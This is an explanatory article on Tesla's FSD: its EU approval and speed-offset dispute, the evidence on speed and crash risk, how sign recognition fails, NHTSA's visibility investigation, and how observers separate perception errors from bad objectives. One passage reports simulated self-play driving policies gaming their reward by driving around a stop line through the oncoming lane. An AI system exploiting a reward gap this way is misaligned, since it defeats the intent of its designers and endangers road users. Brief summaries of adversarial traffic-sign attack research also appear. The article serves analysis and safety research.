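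RDW has published little about its reasoning on speed. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs of its own, over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, and an independent review of Tesla's statistics. It adds that nearly 40,000 cars had since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It does not define a relevant incident or discuss the speed request.

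Speed Offset was the more contentious of the two features. It originally went up to 50%, which allows 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. The offset raises the car's maximum speed, and the car still adapts to the situation below that maximum, but Traficom noted that the offset also enables intentional speeding. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported that on 3 November RDW announced it had approved Tesla's request to lower the maximum offset to 10%. Germany had already negotiated this cap as a condition of its support, according to *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) on the trade site Tesla Mag. The offset now returns to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default. RDW did not specify which functions, but the contextual one is the obvious candidate. If so, Tesla keeps the exemption it asked for, but drivers have to switch the behaviour on.

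By then nine other countries had recognised the Dutch approval, among them Belgium, Denmark and Estonia. Approval across the EU needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. On 1 December the European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels road safety group, wrote in its *Q&A* (2026) that the vote might take place on 15 December. The Danish road authority told Reuters that if the vote fails, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, as do the national approvals based on it.

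None of these decisions makes speeding legal. The exemption is from a rule about how manufacturers may build cars, and drivers must still obey the speed limit, as the Danish authority said. An Estonian official gave the driver's ultimate responsibility as a reason for approving FSD despite worries about speed. Tesla defends Speed Offset similarly, saying that the human is in control and can take over at any time, according to InsideEVs. Holding the driver responsible determines who pays the fine, but it doesn't make the objective any better by the standard of the law.

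### Should a car keep up with speeding traffic?

Traficom reports two arguments from Tesla for flexibility on speed limits. A car that has detected too low a limit could drive too slowly for the road, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic that doesn't. A Tesla owner writing for Electrek also makes the second argument, saying nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone while traffic flows at 60. He complains that FSD version 14 removed the setting that let him choose his own margin and replaced it with fixed profiles.

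In a letter of 30 April obtained by Reuters, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended a vote against FSD unless Tesla removes the ability to exceed speed limits. It wrote that letting automated systems speed systematically "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits". The European Transport Safety Council asked the EU to reject both speed functions in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). An EU exemption could also set a precedent, because the Commission would have to adapt its legislation to the new technology, and after about two years every manufacturer could use it, according to Traficom.

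Some of the dispute is about physics. Suppose a child runs out in the Electrek writer's example. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², a car doing 50 km/h stops in 27.7 metres. A car doing 60 km/h is still moving at 40 km/h after the same distance. A computer may react faster than a person, but even with no reaction time, the faster car would be doing 33 km/h at the point where the slower one stopped.

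The best-known support for matching traffic comes from Solomon's *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964), which found that cars travelling near the average speed had the fewest crashes per mile. But some of the slow cars were slowing down to turn. When West and Dunn (1971) left turning vehicles out of a later analysis, much of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared. *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (Kloeden, McLean and colleagues, 1997) studied 60 km/h zones in Adelaide and found that the risk of a casualty crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above 60, with no clear increase in risk below 60.

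Cars that keep to the limit also slow the cars behind them. In Göran Nilsson's widely used model, fatal crashes vary with about the fourth power of average traffic speed, so a 5% drop in average speed would cut them by about 19%. A few thousand cars won't lower the average that much, but the precedent would apply to every manufacturer's cars.

The evidence therefore favours keeping to the speed limit on city streets, and a policy that follows traffic above the limit there has a bad objective, judged by both crash risk and the law. The case for matching the speed of traffic is stronger on motorways, where there are no pedestrians and large speed differences matter more. Tesla's figure of 98% combines city streets and motorways.

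### What a maker leaves uncorrected

Tesla stated its intention in the European filing. In the United States, the evidence of its intention comes partly from Reuters' 2026 interviews with nine former labellers and a former self-driving engineer. Labellers watch customers' clips and pass the problems they see on to engineers. The cars in the clips often speed, according to the Reuters report as published by Telegraph India. Futurism's summary of the same report says that at least five labellers routinely saw cars exceed the limit, and that engineers and managers gave speeding lower priority than rarer failures.

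If the account is right, Tesla knew about the speeding and mostly left it alone. Leaving it alone is different from designing it, but a network that has copied speeding from human drivers will keep speeding until somebody corrects it.

The interviews don't show why any particular car was speeding. Reuters did not review the videos, and labellers saw only the clips that Tesla assigned to them. Some drivers may have chosen a fast profile. Some cars may have misread the limit, and a busy team could also have given that error low priority. Two of the interviewees said the cars sometimes fail to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks, which Tesla would have good reason to work on first.

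### Ranking the rules

Arguments about flow and limits tend to stay vague because nobody says which rule should win. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to write this down in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification Using Rulebooks*. In their scheme, each rule r gives every possible path x a violation score r(x), which is zero if the path respects the rule and grows as the violation gets worse. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order, and the order may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Path x is at least as good as path y if

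for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In words, a path may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one.

Suppose a car could drive at any of three speeds on a road with a 50 km/h limit, where traffic is doing 60. Rule L measures how far the car's speed is above the limit, in km/h, and rule F measures how far it is below the speed of traffic. Rule S matters where something blocks the view. It measures how much longer the stopping distance is, in metres, than the distance the car can see to be clear. Here a parked van limits that clear distance to 30 metres, and the reaction time and braking are the same as before.

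| Speed | L (over the limit) | F (below traffic) | S (stopping distance beyond clear view) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 55 km/h | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 60 km/h | 10 | 0 | 6.5 |

On an open road, S is zero at every speed, so only L and F affect the choice. If L ranks above F, the car should drive at 50. If F ranks above L, it should drive at 60. If the rulebook leaves them unranked, no speed beats any other, so all three are acceptable. With the van there and S ranked highest, 50 is the best speed whichever way L and F are ranked.

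A strict ranking of L and F never produces the compromise of 55. To get it, whoever writes the rulebook has to change a rule, for example by having L count only speeds more than 10% above the limit. L then scores 0, 0 and 5, and with L ranked first the car should drive at 55. The European cap on Speed Offset works in much the same way. With the earlier margin of 50%, L would be zero at all three speeds and the car should drive at 60.

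The planner in the first section used points, and three seconds of delay outweighed the penalty for a rolling stop. With a ranking that puts "stop fully" above "avoid delay", no amount of delay can justify a rolling stop. This rigidity is also the scheme's main drawback, since exceeding the limit by 1 km/h would count for more than slowing traffic by 30 km/h. A regulator, a manufacturer or a legislature also still has to choose the order, because it can't be derived from the mathematics.

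A rulebook can only score the world as the software perceives it. Suppose the true limit is 70 but the software detects 50. If L ranks above F, the car drives at 50 and holds up traffic, which is a perception failure under a sound objective. If F ranks above L, the car drives at 60, which is legal, and the misreading causes no trouble. But the same ranking makes the car speed wherever it has read the limit correctly and traffic is exceeding it. A narrower remedy would rank F above L only when the software has low confidence in the detected limit, which is close to how Traficom describes Tesla's function.

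Tesla doesn't claim to plan this way. In its filing, it says that FSD's path comes from a "continuous probabilistic optimization" that is incompatible with deterministic, rules-based regulation. An outsider could still use a rulebook to score the paths FSD drives. If a car has a clear view and the correct limit, and regularly picks 60 over 50, it behaves as if F ranked above L, whatever its network computes. The outsider can conclude this only if they know the car had the correct limit.

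## What does it look like when a car misreads signs and signals?

A driving system can miss a sign, mistake it for another, get a signal's colour wrong, or assign a sign or signal to the wrong lane. It can also detect a sign too late, detect one that isn't there, or rely on a map that conflicts with the camera image. Most of these errors affect the car's speed. Few trigger a warning, because the software usually has no way to detect that it has misread a sign.

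### Seven kinds of error

When the software fails to detect a hazard, the car doesn't respond to it. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports a driver's account that FSD did not slow down for a railway crossing in fog while a train was moving, and that he swerved at the last moment. If his account is right, the car would have kept a steady speed until he intervened.

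A car that misclassifies a sign can still appear to drive normally. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), researchers altered speed limit signs so that a commercial car's sign reader consistently misread them. A car that acted on such a reading would change speed smoothly and at the right place, but to the wrong speed.

Low sun can make it hard to tell which lamp of a traffic light is lit. If the software reads red as green, the car drives through at its usual speed or, if stopped, accelerates as it normally would. Some of the complaints in NHTSA's red-light investigation may describe this error.

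The lurch during Musk's version 12 drive was probably a lane error. The car set off just as the left-turn light changed, and simply misreading its own red light would not explain that timing.

Whether a detection is late depends partly on the car's speed. A car travelling at 45 mph that first detects a stop sign 50 metres away has to brake at about 4 m/s², twice the rate of gentle braking. If it first detects the sign at 25 metres, it has to brake at about 8 m/s², which may not be possible on a wet road.

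*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested two production cars with images designed to fool their sign recognition. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign that wasn't there. A car that obeyed the false limit would brake hard on an open road.

At roadworks, the speed limit stored in the map often differs from the one the camera reads. If the map lists 55 mph, a temporary sign shows 25, and the software uses the map's limit, the car continues at 55 even though its camera read the sign correctly. Part-time limits also cause problems because a map can store a school zone's limit without showing whether it is in force. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in active school zones. The agency's summary, *Exceeds posted speed limits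 in active school zones* (2026), gives no cause, so the alleged speeding may have had nothing to do with a map.

| Error | Likely speed trace | Likely display and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| No detection | Steady speed until the driver or another hazard intervenes | No sign, no warning |
| Wrong class | Smooth change to the wrong speed | Wrong sign, no warning |
| Wrong signal colour | Normal driving through red, or a smooth stop at green | Wrong colour, no warning |
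| Wrong lane | A start or slowdown that matches another lane's signal | Right signal, wrongly treated as the car's own |
| Seen too late | Steady speed, then abrupt braking, perhaps past the line | Sign appears late, perhaps with a collision warning if there is traffic |
| False sign | Sudden slowing with nothing ahead | A sign that isn't there |
| Map contradicts camera | Speed changes where the map has the new limit, or wavers between two limits | Displayed limit may differ from the posted one |

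Most of the table is inference from how these systems work. The closest thing to a large set of records is complaints about sudden slowing, which Tesla owners call phantom braking. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), complaints typically describe the car losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed over one to three seconds. That is a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² (mild) to about 9 m/s² (emergency braking). The drivers saw no vehicle ahead that would explain it, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. They typically pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown.

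Automatic emergency braking is separate from the driving system and comes with audible and visual collision alerts, so a sudden slowdown without those alerts probably came from the driving system.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Driving software can't warn about an object it has missed, but it can monitor whether the cameras have a clear view. Tesla introduced a function for this, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, when it began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone in mid-2021.

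In October 2024 NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another reportedly injured someone, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

NHTSA closed this first phase on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then the count was nine crashes, still with one death. The same day, the agency raised the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million. This step could provide the basis for seeking a recall, according to a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics.

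NHTSA also changed its description of the problem. In 2024 it described a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, and by 2026 it described a failure to detect degraded camera performance and warn the driver. The alleged defect is now in how the car monitors its own cameras, and a car could have it without crashing.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A car that loses track of the vehicle it was following may speed up because its software is now planning for an empty lane, while a car that never detected the vehicle should continue as before.

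These crashes are much easier to attribute to perception than a rolling stop is, because no maker would train a car to hit the one in front. The objective may still have contributed. A careful driver slows down when fog shortens the view, so software that detected the fog but kept its speed would have a bad objective, judged by crash risk.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of the previous November. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It probably would have made no difference in the other six, and it may not have prevented the three. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have caused crashes to be under-reported, so there may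 have been more than nine. In the new phase, NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of performance in glare. It's less clear how this would help in thick fog or dust, where much of the light from the object never reaches the camera.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One is for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact in each crash. Another concerns a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The agency also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. According to the letter, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions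 had impaired FSD.

The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one for crash data. The deadline for the question about the chime did not change. A Digital Trends article written after a crash on 13 October mentions no recall resulting from the investigation.

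### How well do cars read signs?

Published tests of sign reading are often small. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) used about 35 minutes of driving, past 39 fixed signs for 25 or 55 mph, to test a research system that reads speed limits in construction zones. The system's precision, the share of its reports that were right, was 95.45%, and its recall, the share of real signs it found, was 53.85%. These figures correspond to 21 signs read correctly, 18 missed and one false report.

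The researchers attribute the misses to poor visibility, such as rain at night or heavy fog. The system missed nearly half the signs, but speed limit signs repeat, and in nine of the ten video clips it caught at least one. A car usually gets only one chance to detect a stop sign. The system also read all three electronic message boards that it captured clearly, but could not reliably read the four that were blurred or incomplete.

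A system could also name a sign correctly and still disobey it, for example by driving down a bicycle lane. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used 34 signs in a field experiment and generated a written rule for each as well as a category. The rule for a bicycle-lane sign was that motor vehicles may not enter or use the lane.

Researchers have also tested sign readers by altering signs on purpose. These tests show how far a network's reading can depart from a person's, though not how often cars misread ordinary signs. In the best-known example, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The network they targeted misclassified the sign in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

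That network was a classifier, which only has to name a sign, whereas a driving system must first find the sign in a street scene. Another group obtained data from Eykholt and colleagues and reported that physical adversarial stop signs did not fool standard detectors at the time (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017).

Neither paper showed what would happen in a car that people can buy. To find out, Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), and presented the results at a security conference in 2025. They list five possible models, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3, but don't reveal which four they used. Two of the cars could display stop signs and three could display speed limits (one could do both), so there were five functions to test. On each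 function, the researchers tried three published ways of altering signs so that software would miss them, each in two versions. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times, in afternoon sunshine on the roof of a parking structure.

All five functions read the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two, both on the same car, hid the stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the papers that introduced the three methods reported an average of 51.6% against systems other than the ones the methods were built on. So success against research networks is a poor guide to success against production cars.

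The perfect score on unaltered signs is weaker evidence than it seems. Even with fifteen successes in fifteen runs, the true miss rate could be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. The cars were also moving at only 5 mph, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with 2.5 seconds at 45 mph.

Wang and colleagues think one reason for the low success rate is memory. In three of the four cars, the software kept a sign in memory after the researchers had shown it for one second, even if they then hid it for a minute, and cleared it only when the car passed the spot. The speed limit displays also showed a new limit only as the car was passing the sign. The dashboard is therefore a poor guide to what the camera detects at a given moment, since it may show a stop sign that has been out of view for a minute or leave out a speed limit because the car hasn't reached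 the sign yet.

Memory also makes missed signs rarer and false signs more common. Suppose the software gets ten separate looks at a stop sign and misses it in half of them. It fails to remember the sign only if all ten looks fail, which has a probability of

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is no sign, but each look has a 5% chance of a false detection. The probability that at least one false sign gets into memory is

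1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

These calculations assume that the looks are independent. In fog they aren't, because fog can spoil all ten at once, so memory helps least in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating. In clear weather, though, a manufacturer whose software remembers signs has a good reason to require more certainty before the software accepts one.

### How certain does the software have to be?

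A detector usually gives each possible sign a confidence score between 0 and 1. The maker chooses a threshold, and the software reports the sign only if the score is above it.

Suppose the score p is an accurate estimate of the probability that a stop sign is really there. Reporting the sign risks braking for nothing, with probability 1 − p, and leaving it out risks driving through a real stop sign, with probability p. If needless braking has a cost B and a missed sign has a cost M, reporting is the better choice when

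pM > (1 − p)B, which means p > B ÷ (B + M)

A maker who considers a missed stop sign nine times as bad as needless braking should set the threshold at 0.1. One who considers them equally bad should set it at 0.5, and one who considers needless braking three times as bad should set it at 0.75. If a branch covers half of a stop sign, so that the score is 0.6, the car stops with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5 but drives through with 0.75.

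The car that drives through has had a perception failure, because its planner never received the sign. But its camera and network performed exactly as well as those in a car that stopped. The difference was how much the maker wanted to avoid unnecessary braking, a preference we would normally look for in the objective. What looks like an inability to detect the sign is the result of someone's choice, as with the signs that Tesla reportedly told labellers to ignore.

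Carmakers have good reason to want certainty. At about 36 cycles per second, FSD processes the scene about 130,000 times an hour. If one cycle in 100,000 falsely detected a stop sign and the car acted on each detection, it would brake unnecessarily more than once an hour.

The work-zone system's developers wrote that they "prioritized reliable correct detections". If a lower threshold had found nine more signs but also produced six more false reports, precision would have fallen to 81% and recall would have risen to 77%. The change would be worthwhile if a missed sign were more than two-thirds as bad as a false one. This is hard to judge for speed limits, because a false 55 in a 25 zone could be more dangerous than no reading at all.

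Someone also has to decide how bad each mix-up between signs is. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades these mix-ups from 0 to 2. Mistaking a stop sign for any speed limit gets a 2. So does reading a 30 sign as an 80, which makes the car speed, and reading an 80 as a 30, which makes it drive too slowly. Another developer could reasonably grade these errors differently and so prefer a different sign reader.

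Phantom braking can create strong pressure for a higher threshold. NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents and no crashes among 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. Tesla released updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026 without requiring any action, citing a low demonstrated hazard.

Reports may have fallen because owners grew tired of complaining. Tesla may also have built a better detector, which would reduce both needless braking and missed objects, or raised a threshold, which would reduce needless braking but cause more misses. Three days after closing the case, NHTSA asked Tesla about this trade-off in its letter on low visibility. It requested details of every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility. Tesla must say whether it used methods such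 as "threshold tuning" and whether missed detections increased as a result.

Tesla has also worked on the opposite error, in which the software misses a blocked camera. In one case from an investigation of Smart Summon, which moves the car through a parking area with nobody at the wheel, a car failed to detect a blocked camera and hit parked vehicles. In January 2025 Tesla sent out updates to make the software miss fewer blockages from snow or condensation, according to Electrek. If Tesla did this by lowering a detection threshold, it should expect more false reports of blocked cameras.

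Alerts to the driver involve the same choice. A chime that sounds in every patch of low sun will soon annoy drivers, and they may learn to ignore it, but if it sounds only when the software detects a problem with near certainty, it may come too late to help.

An end-to-end network may have no threshold for an engineer to look up, but training can have the same effect as one. If the developer heavily penalises needless braking, the network can learn to slow down only for signs that are very clear in the image.

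## Why can the same violation come from either cause?

A simple decision model shows how a missed sign or a bad objective can produce the same roll on its own.

### Two cars at the same junction

Suppose the software assigns a probability p to a stop sign applying to the car's lane. Its objective charges V for rolling through a real sign and D for stopping, which costs time and comfort. The expected cost of rolling is pV, so the car stops when

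pV > D

When D is 1, both cars roll through the stop sign. In car A, p is 0.98 and V is 1, so the expected penalty for rolling is 0.98, which is less than D. Car A has detected the sign despite the dirt, but its objective is bad by the standard of traffic law. In car B, p is 0.02 and V is 20, so the expected penalty is only 0.4. Car B's objective heavily penalizes running a stop sign, but its software has barely detected this one under the dirt.

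Two conditions can be changed separately. A crossing car with priority adds 4 to V, because rolling now risks a crash. Cleaning the sign raises p to 0.98. The table gives the expected cost of rolling in each case, and includes a car C with intermediate values of both p and V.

| Car | p | V | Dirty sign, empty junction | Dirty sign, crossing car | Clean sign, empty junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
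| A | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98, rolls | 4.90, stops | 0.98, rolls |
| B | 0.02 | 20 | 0.40, rolls | 0.48, rolls | 19.60, stops |
| C | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.75, rolls | 2.75, stops | 1.47, stops |

A and B behave differently only when conditions change. Car C has a little of each fault, and its roll has no single cause, because either a clean sign or a V of 2.1 would have made it stop. A car with both faults in full (p = 0.02 and V = 0.5) rolls in all three situations. It stops only if the sign is clean and another car is crossing, when the expected penalty for rolling is 0.98 × 4.5, or 4.41.

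In a real car, B's software may detect the crossing car but wrongly treat B as having the right of way. It would still brake once a collision looked likely, with or without a sign. So B would probably brake late and hard, while A would brake early and stop near the line. When a car brakes may therefore be more informative than whether it stops.

### What behaviour alone leaves open

In principle, an experimenter who can vary D could work out p from the car's behavior by finding the highest stopping cost at which the car still stops. For car B, this limit is 0.40 at the empty junction and 0.48 with a crossing car. The difference of 0.08 equals 4p, so p is 0.02. For car A, the limits are 0.98 and 4.90, a difference of 3.92, so p is 0.98.

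But the calculation depends on the penalty of 4 for rolling. Another car could assign the dirty sign a probability of 0.98, with a penalty of only 0.41 for rolling and only 0.08 more when a car is crossing. Its limits would also be 0.40 and 0.48. This car has detected the sign almost perfectly and gives almost no weight to a crash, yet it drives exactly as B does until somebody cleans the sign. We would normally diagnose a missed sign, because we assume that no maker would give crashes so little weight.

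Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this problem. They were writing about how a machine could infer human preferences, but the argument also works for a car. They describe whoever is acting by a reward function R, which contains the preferences, and a planner g, which turns preferences into a policy π:

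g(R) = π

Their planner, g, is broader than the planning stage of a driving system, because it includes every error and bias between preferences and actions. A missed sign would belong to g, and a low V would belong to R. Suppose an observer knows π for every possible situation and wants to recover g and R. For any R, some g fits, because g can be defined to produce π whatever reward function it receives.

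At least three absurd explanations therefore fit everything car B will ever do:

- It has no preferences, and its planner simply produces this driving.
- It plans perfectly and prefers exactly what it does, including rolling past dirty signs and stopping at clean ones.
- It prefers the opposite of everything it does, and its planner always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that these absurd explanations are among the simplest available, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces g and R. Each absurd explanation needs only a description of π and a few extra lines, whereas a sensible one must also specify which actions were mistakes. Reversing both the preferences and the planner also turns any sensible explanation into its opposite and adds almost no length. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, and they offer only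 qualitative arguments for their conjecture that sensible explanations are longer.

To get an answer, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about preferences or planning that observation can't supply. For the two cars, we assumed that cleaning a sign changes p but not V, that a crossing car makes rolling substantially worse, and that the software picks whichever option it estimates to be better. Most engineers would accept all of these, but they can be false. Suppose towns that clean their signs also fine more drivers, so people there stop more often. A network that copied those drivers could detect dirty and clean signs equally well and still stop only at the clean ones. This realistic case is close to the second absurd explanation.

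The choice of assumption can also determine which cause we infer. If we assume that a car's cameras have read every stop sign, every roll looks deliberate, which was Jalopnik's argument about Mad Max mode. If we instead assume that errors are random, a car that misses the same faded sign every morning for a month would appear to prefer rolling there, since random errors would not repeat so reliably.

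Looking inside the system can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet with a hand that is very likely to win. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. Opposite preferences can therefore lead to the same call. A printout of her reasoning would show which preference she has, provided its labels mean what they appear to mean. Tesla's recall filing for the rolling-stop function provided this kind of information. The internal numbers of an end-to-end network have no labels, so an engineer first has to work out what they encode.

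### How a bad objective can cause blindness

In the decision model, an engineer could change V without changing p. But an end-to-end network learns to detect a sign from the same demonstrations that teach it what to do there.

With the squared-error loss used in behavioural cloning, we can calculate how strong that reason is. Suppose a share q of otherwise identical junctions has a certain sign, and people drive Δ mph slower at those junctions on average. A network that uses the sign can reduce its average loss, compared with one that ignores it, by

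q(1 − q)Δ²

If half the junctions have the sign and drivers slow down by 10 mph, the reduction is 25. If they slow down by 1 mph, it is 0.25, a hundredth as much. If drivers ignore the sign, it is zero, and nothing in the driving data trains the network to represent the sign.

*End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) trained networks on data like this. A person drove around a simulated town, staying below 60 km/h and trying to avoid collisions but ignoring traffic lights and stop signs. A network can reproduce such driving perfectly without distinguishing red from green. As with signs that labellers skip, an engineer could then diagnose a perception failure, even though the network didn't learn the difference because the demonstrator ignored the lights.

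Ordinary rolling stops are a milder case. On clear approaches in the Omaha recordings, drivers went through without slowing in only 17% of passes. A network that copies these drivers still needs a cue for where to slow down, though it could use the stop line or the shape of the junction instead of the sign.

A network may still learn to represent a sign that demonstrators ignore completely. Developers often start with a network already trained on ordinary photographs, or train it to detect signs as a side task. Either could teach the network to represent the sign, even if using it never helped the network imitate the demonstrators.

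A recent experiment comes close to a real example of car A. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies without human demonstrations by having simulated cars drive among one another and receive rewards and penalties. The policies received the positions of stop lines directly from a map, so they had no camera image to misread, but the training did not penalize them for crossing a stop line. The map of Tartu, Estonia, stored yield lines and stop lines as one type, and the researchers treated them all as yield lines because yield signs are much more common there.

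The policies often committed stop-sign violations when the researchers tested them in CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers watched recordings of 117 violations and found that the cars stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was approaching. In 62% of the violations, there was no other vehicle, or none that mattered to the car's path. In 24%, the car stopped to yield but did so before or after the sign. In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

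We would expect the 62% from car A, but not the 14%, because A stops when another car has priority. The researchers offer the missing penalty as a hypothesis. The policies received every stop line as an input, but training gave them little incentive to use the lines, so the networks may have learned to ignore them.

The red-light violations included a clearer case of a bad objective. In about 16% of the 110 violations the researchers inspected, the car drove around the end of the stop line through the oncoming lane. The line covered only the car's own lane, so the detour avoided the penalty. A policy that had failed to register the red light would have had no reason to make the detour. In most of the other violations, the light changed after the car had crossed the line. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car isn't yet fully inside the junction, but training didn't penalize it. Sisask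 and colleagues can't fully explain why an earlier system called Gigaflow, which they believe had very similar rewards, ran very few red lights.

### Copying the wrong cue

Imitation can also go wrong when the demonstrations are faultless. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network whose camera image includes the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the human driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light rather than from the pedestrian in front. It scores well on recorded drives, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake.

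The researchers reproduced this effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Pong, for instance, they overlaid a symbol for that action on the image. The extra information helped the Pong network predict held-out demonstrations but lowered its score when it played. Across the tasks, networks with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did.

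de Haan and colleagues also cite another group's results from driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one without them. When the networks drove, however, the one with past positions averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38 and covered roughly half the distance.

The proposed remedy is to intervene on a possible cause and see whether an expert driver's answer changes. Switching on the dashboard light doesn't change what the expert would do, so the light can't be the cause of braking. The method trains one network to work with any subset of the possible causes, then uses expert answers or actual driving scores to find the right subset. Later researchers have kept the test. For example, *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) adds icons that depend on the driver's action to simulated driving images, to check whether a network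 will rely on them.

In the same year as de Haan's paper, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a version of the problem in the CARLA simulator. Their network learned from a program that had full knowledge of the simulated town and always obeyed the rules of the road, so there were no bad habits to copy. But a car waiting at a red light almost always stays still from one moment to the next, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. After stopping, it sometimes never moved again.

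The researchers compared training sets of 2 to 100 hours and found that with more data, a larger share of test drives failed because the car stayed put. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. To a driver waiting behind, a car that sits through a green light seems to have misread the signal.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) traced many such failures to one shortcut, repeating the previous action. In a one-minute recording of a car that waits at a red light and then drives off, with 36 decisions a second, a policy that always repeats the last action gets 2,159 of the 2,160 decisions right and misses only the decision to go. According to Wen and colleagues, the problem arises when a demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and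 the network can recover past actions from its input.

The researchers tested this on six simulated robots, not cars. In every case, the imitator's next action was easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's. For the simulated humanoid, the prediction error was nearly 40 times smaller for the imitator than for the expert. Some imitators never started moving. The researchers' remedy trains the network to discard information about the previous action unless that information helps predict the next one. This improved performance significantly.

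At a stop sign, the shortcut would keep a cruising car at its current speed. A pure copycat would drive through even if a car were crossing, the sign were clean, or both, because its speed depends on neither p nor V. It fits neither of our two definitions well, because the network may have registered the sign and nobody trained it to prefer rolling through.

### Shortcuts in current driving networks

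Researchers now often call this the ego-status shortcut, because the network relies on the car's own speed and motion (its ego status) instead of the scene. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, tested a research planner called VAD by replacing its speed input with zero. On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, the average error in its planned path rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres. In a closed-loop simulation, its success rate fell from 16.9% to 3.5%.

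The test probably exaggerates the shortcut's effect. Any planner needs the speed of the car it is driving, and if it treats that car as stationary when it is moving, it will plan badly even if it detects the road accurately.

Tang and colleagues also built a network with a separate branch that plans from the scene without using speed. With the speed input set to zero, its error was 4.08 metres, lower than VAD's, but its normal error was also lower, at 0.47 metres. The zero input therefore raised its error by about 770%, compared with 810% for VAD. The new network did much better than VAD when the researchers entered an unrealistic speed of 100 m/s. Its error rose to about 11 times the normal value, while VAD's rose to about 24 times.

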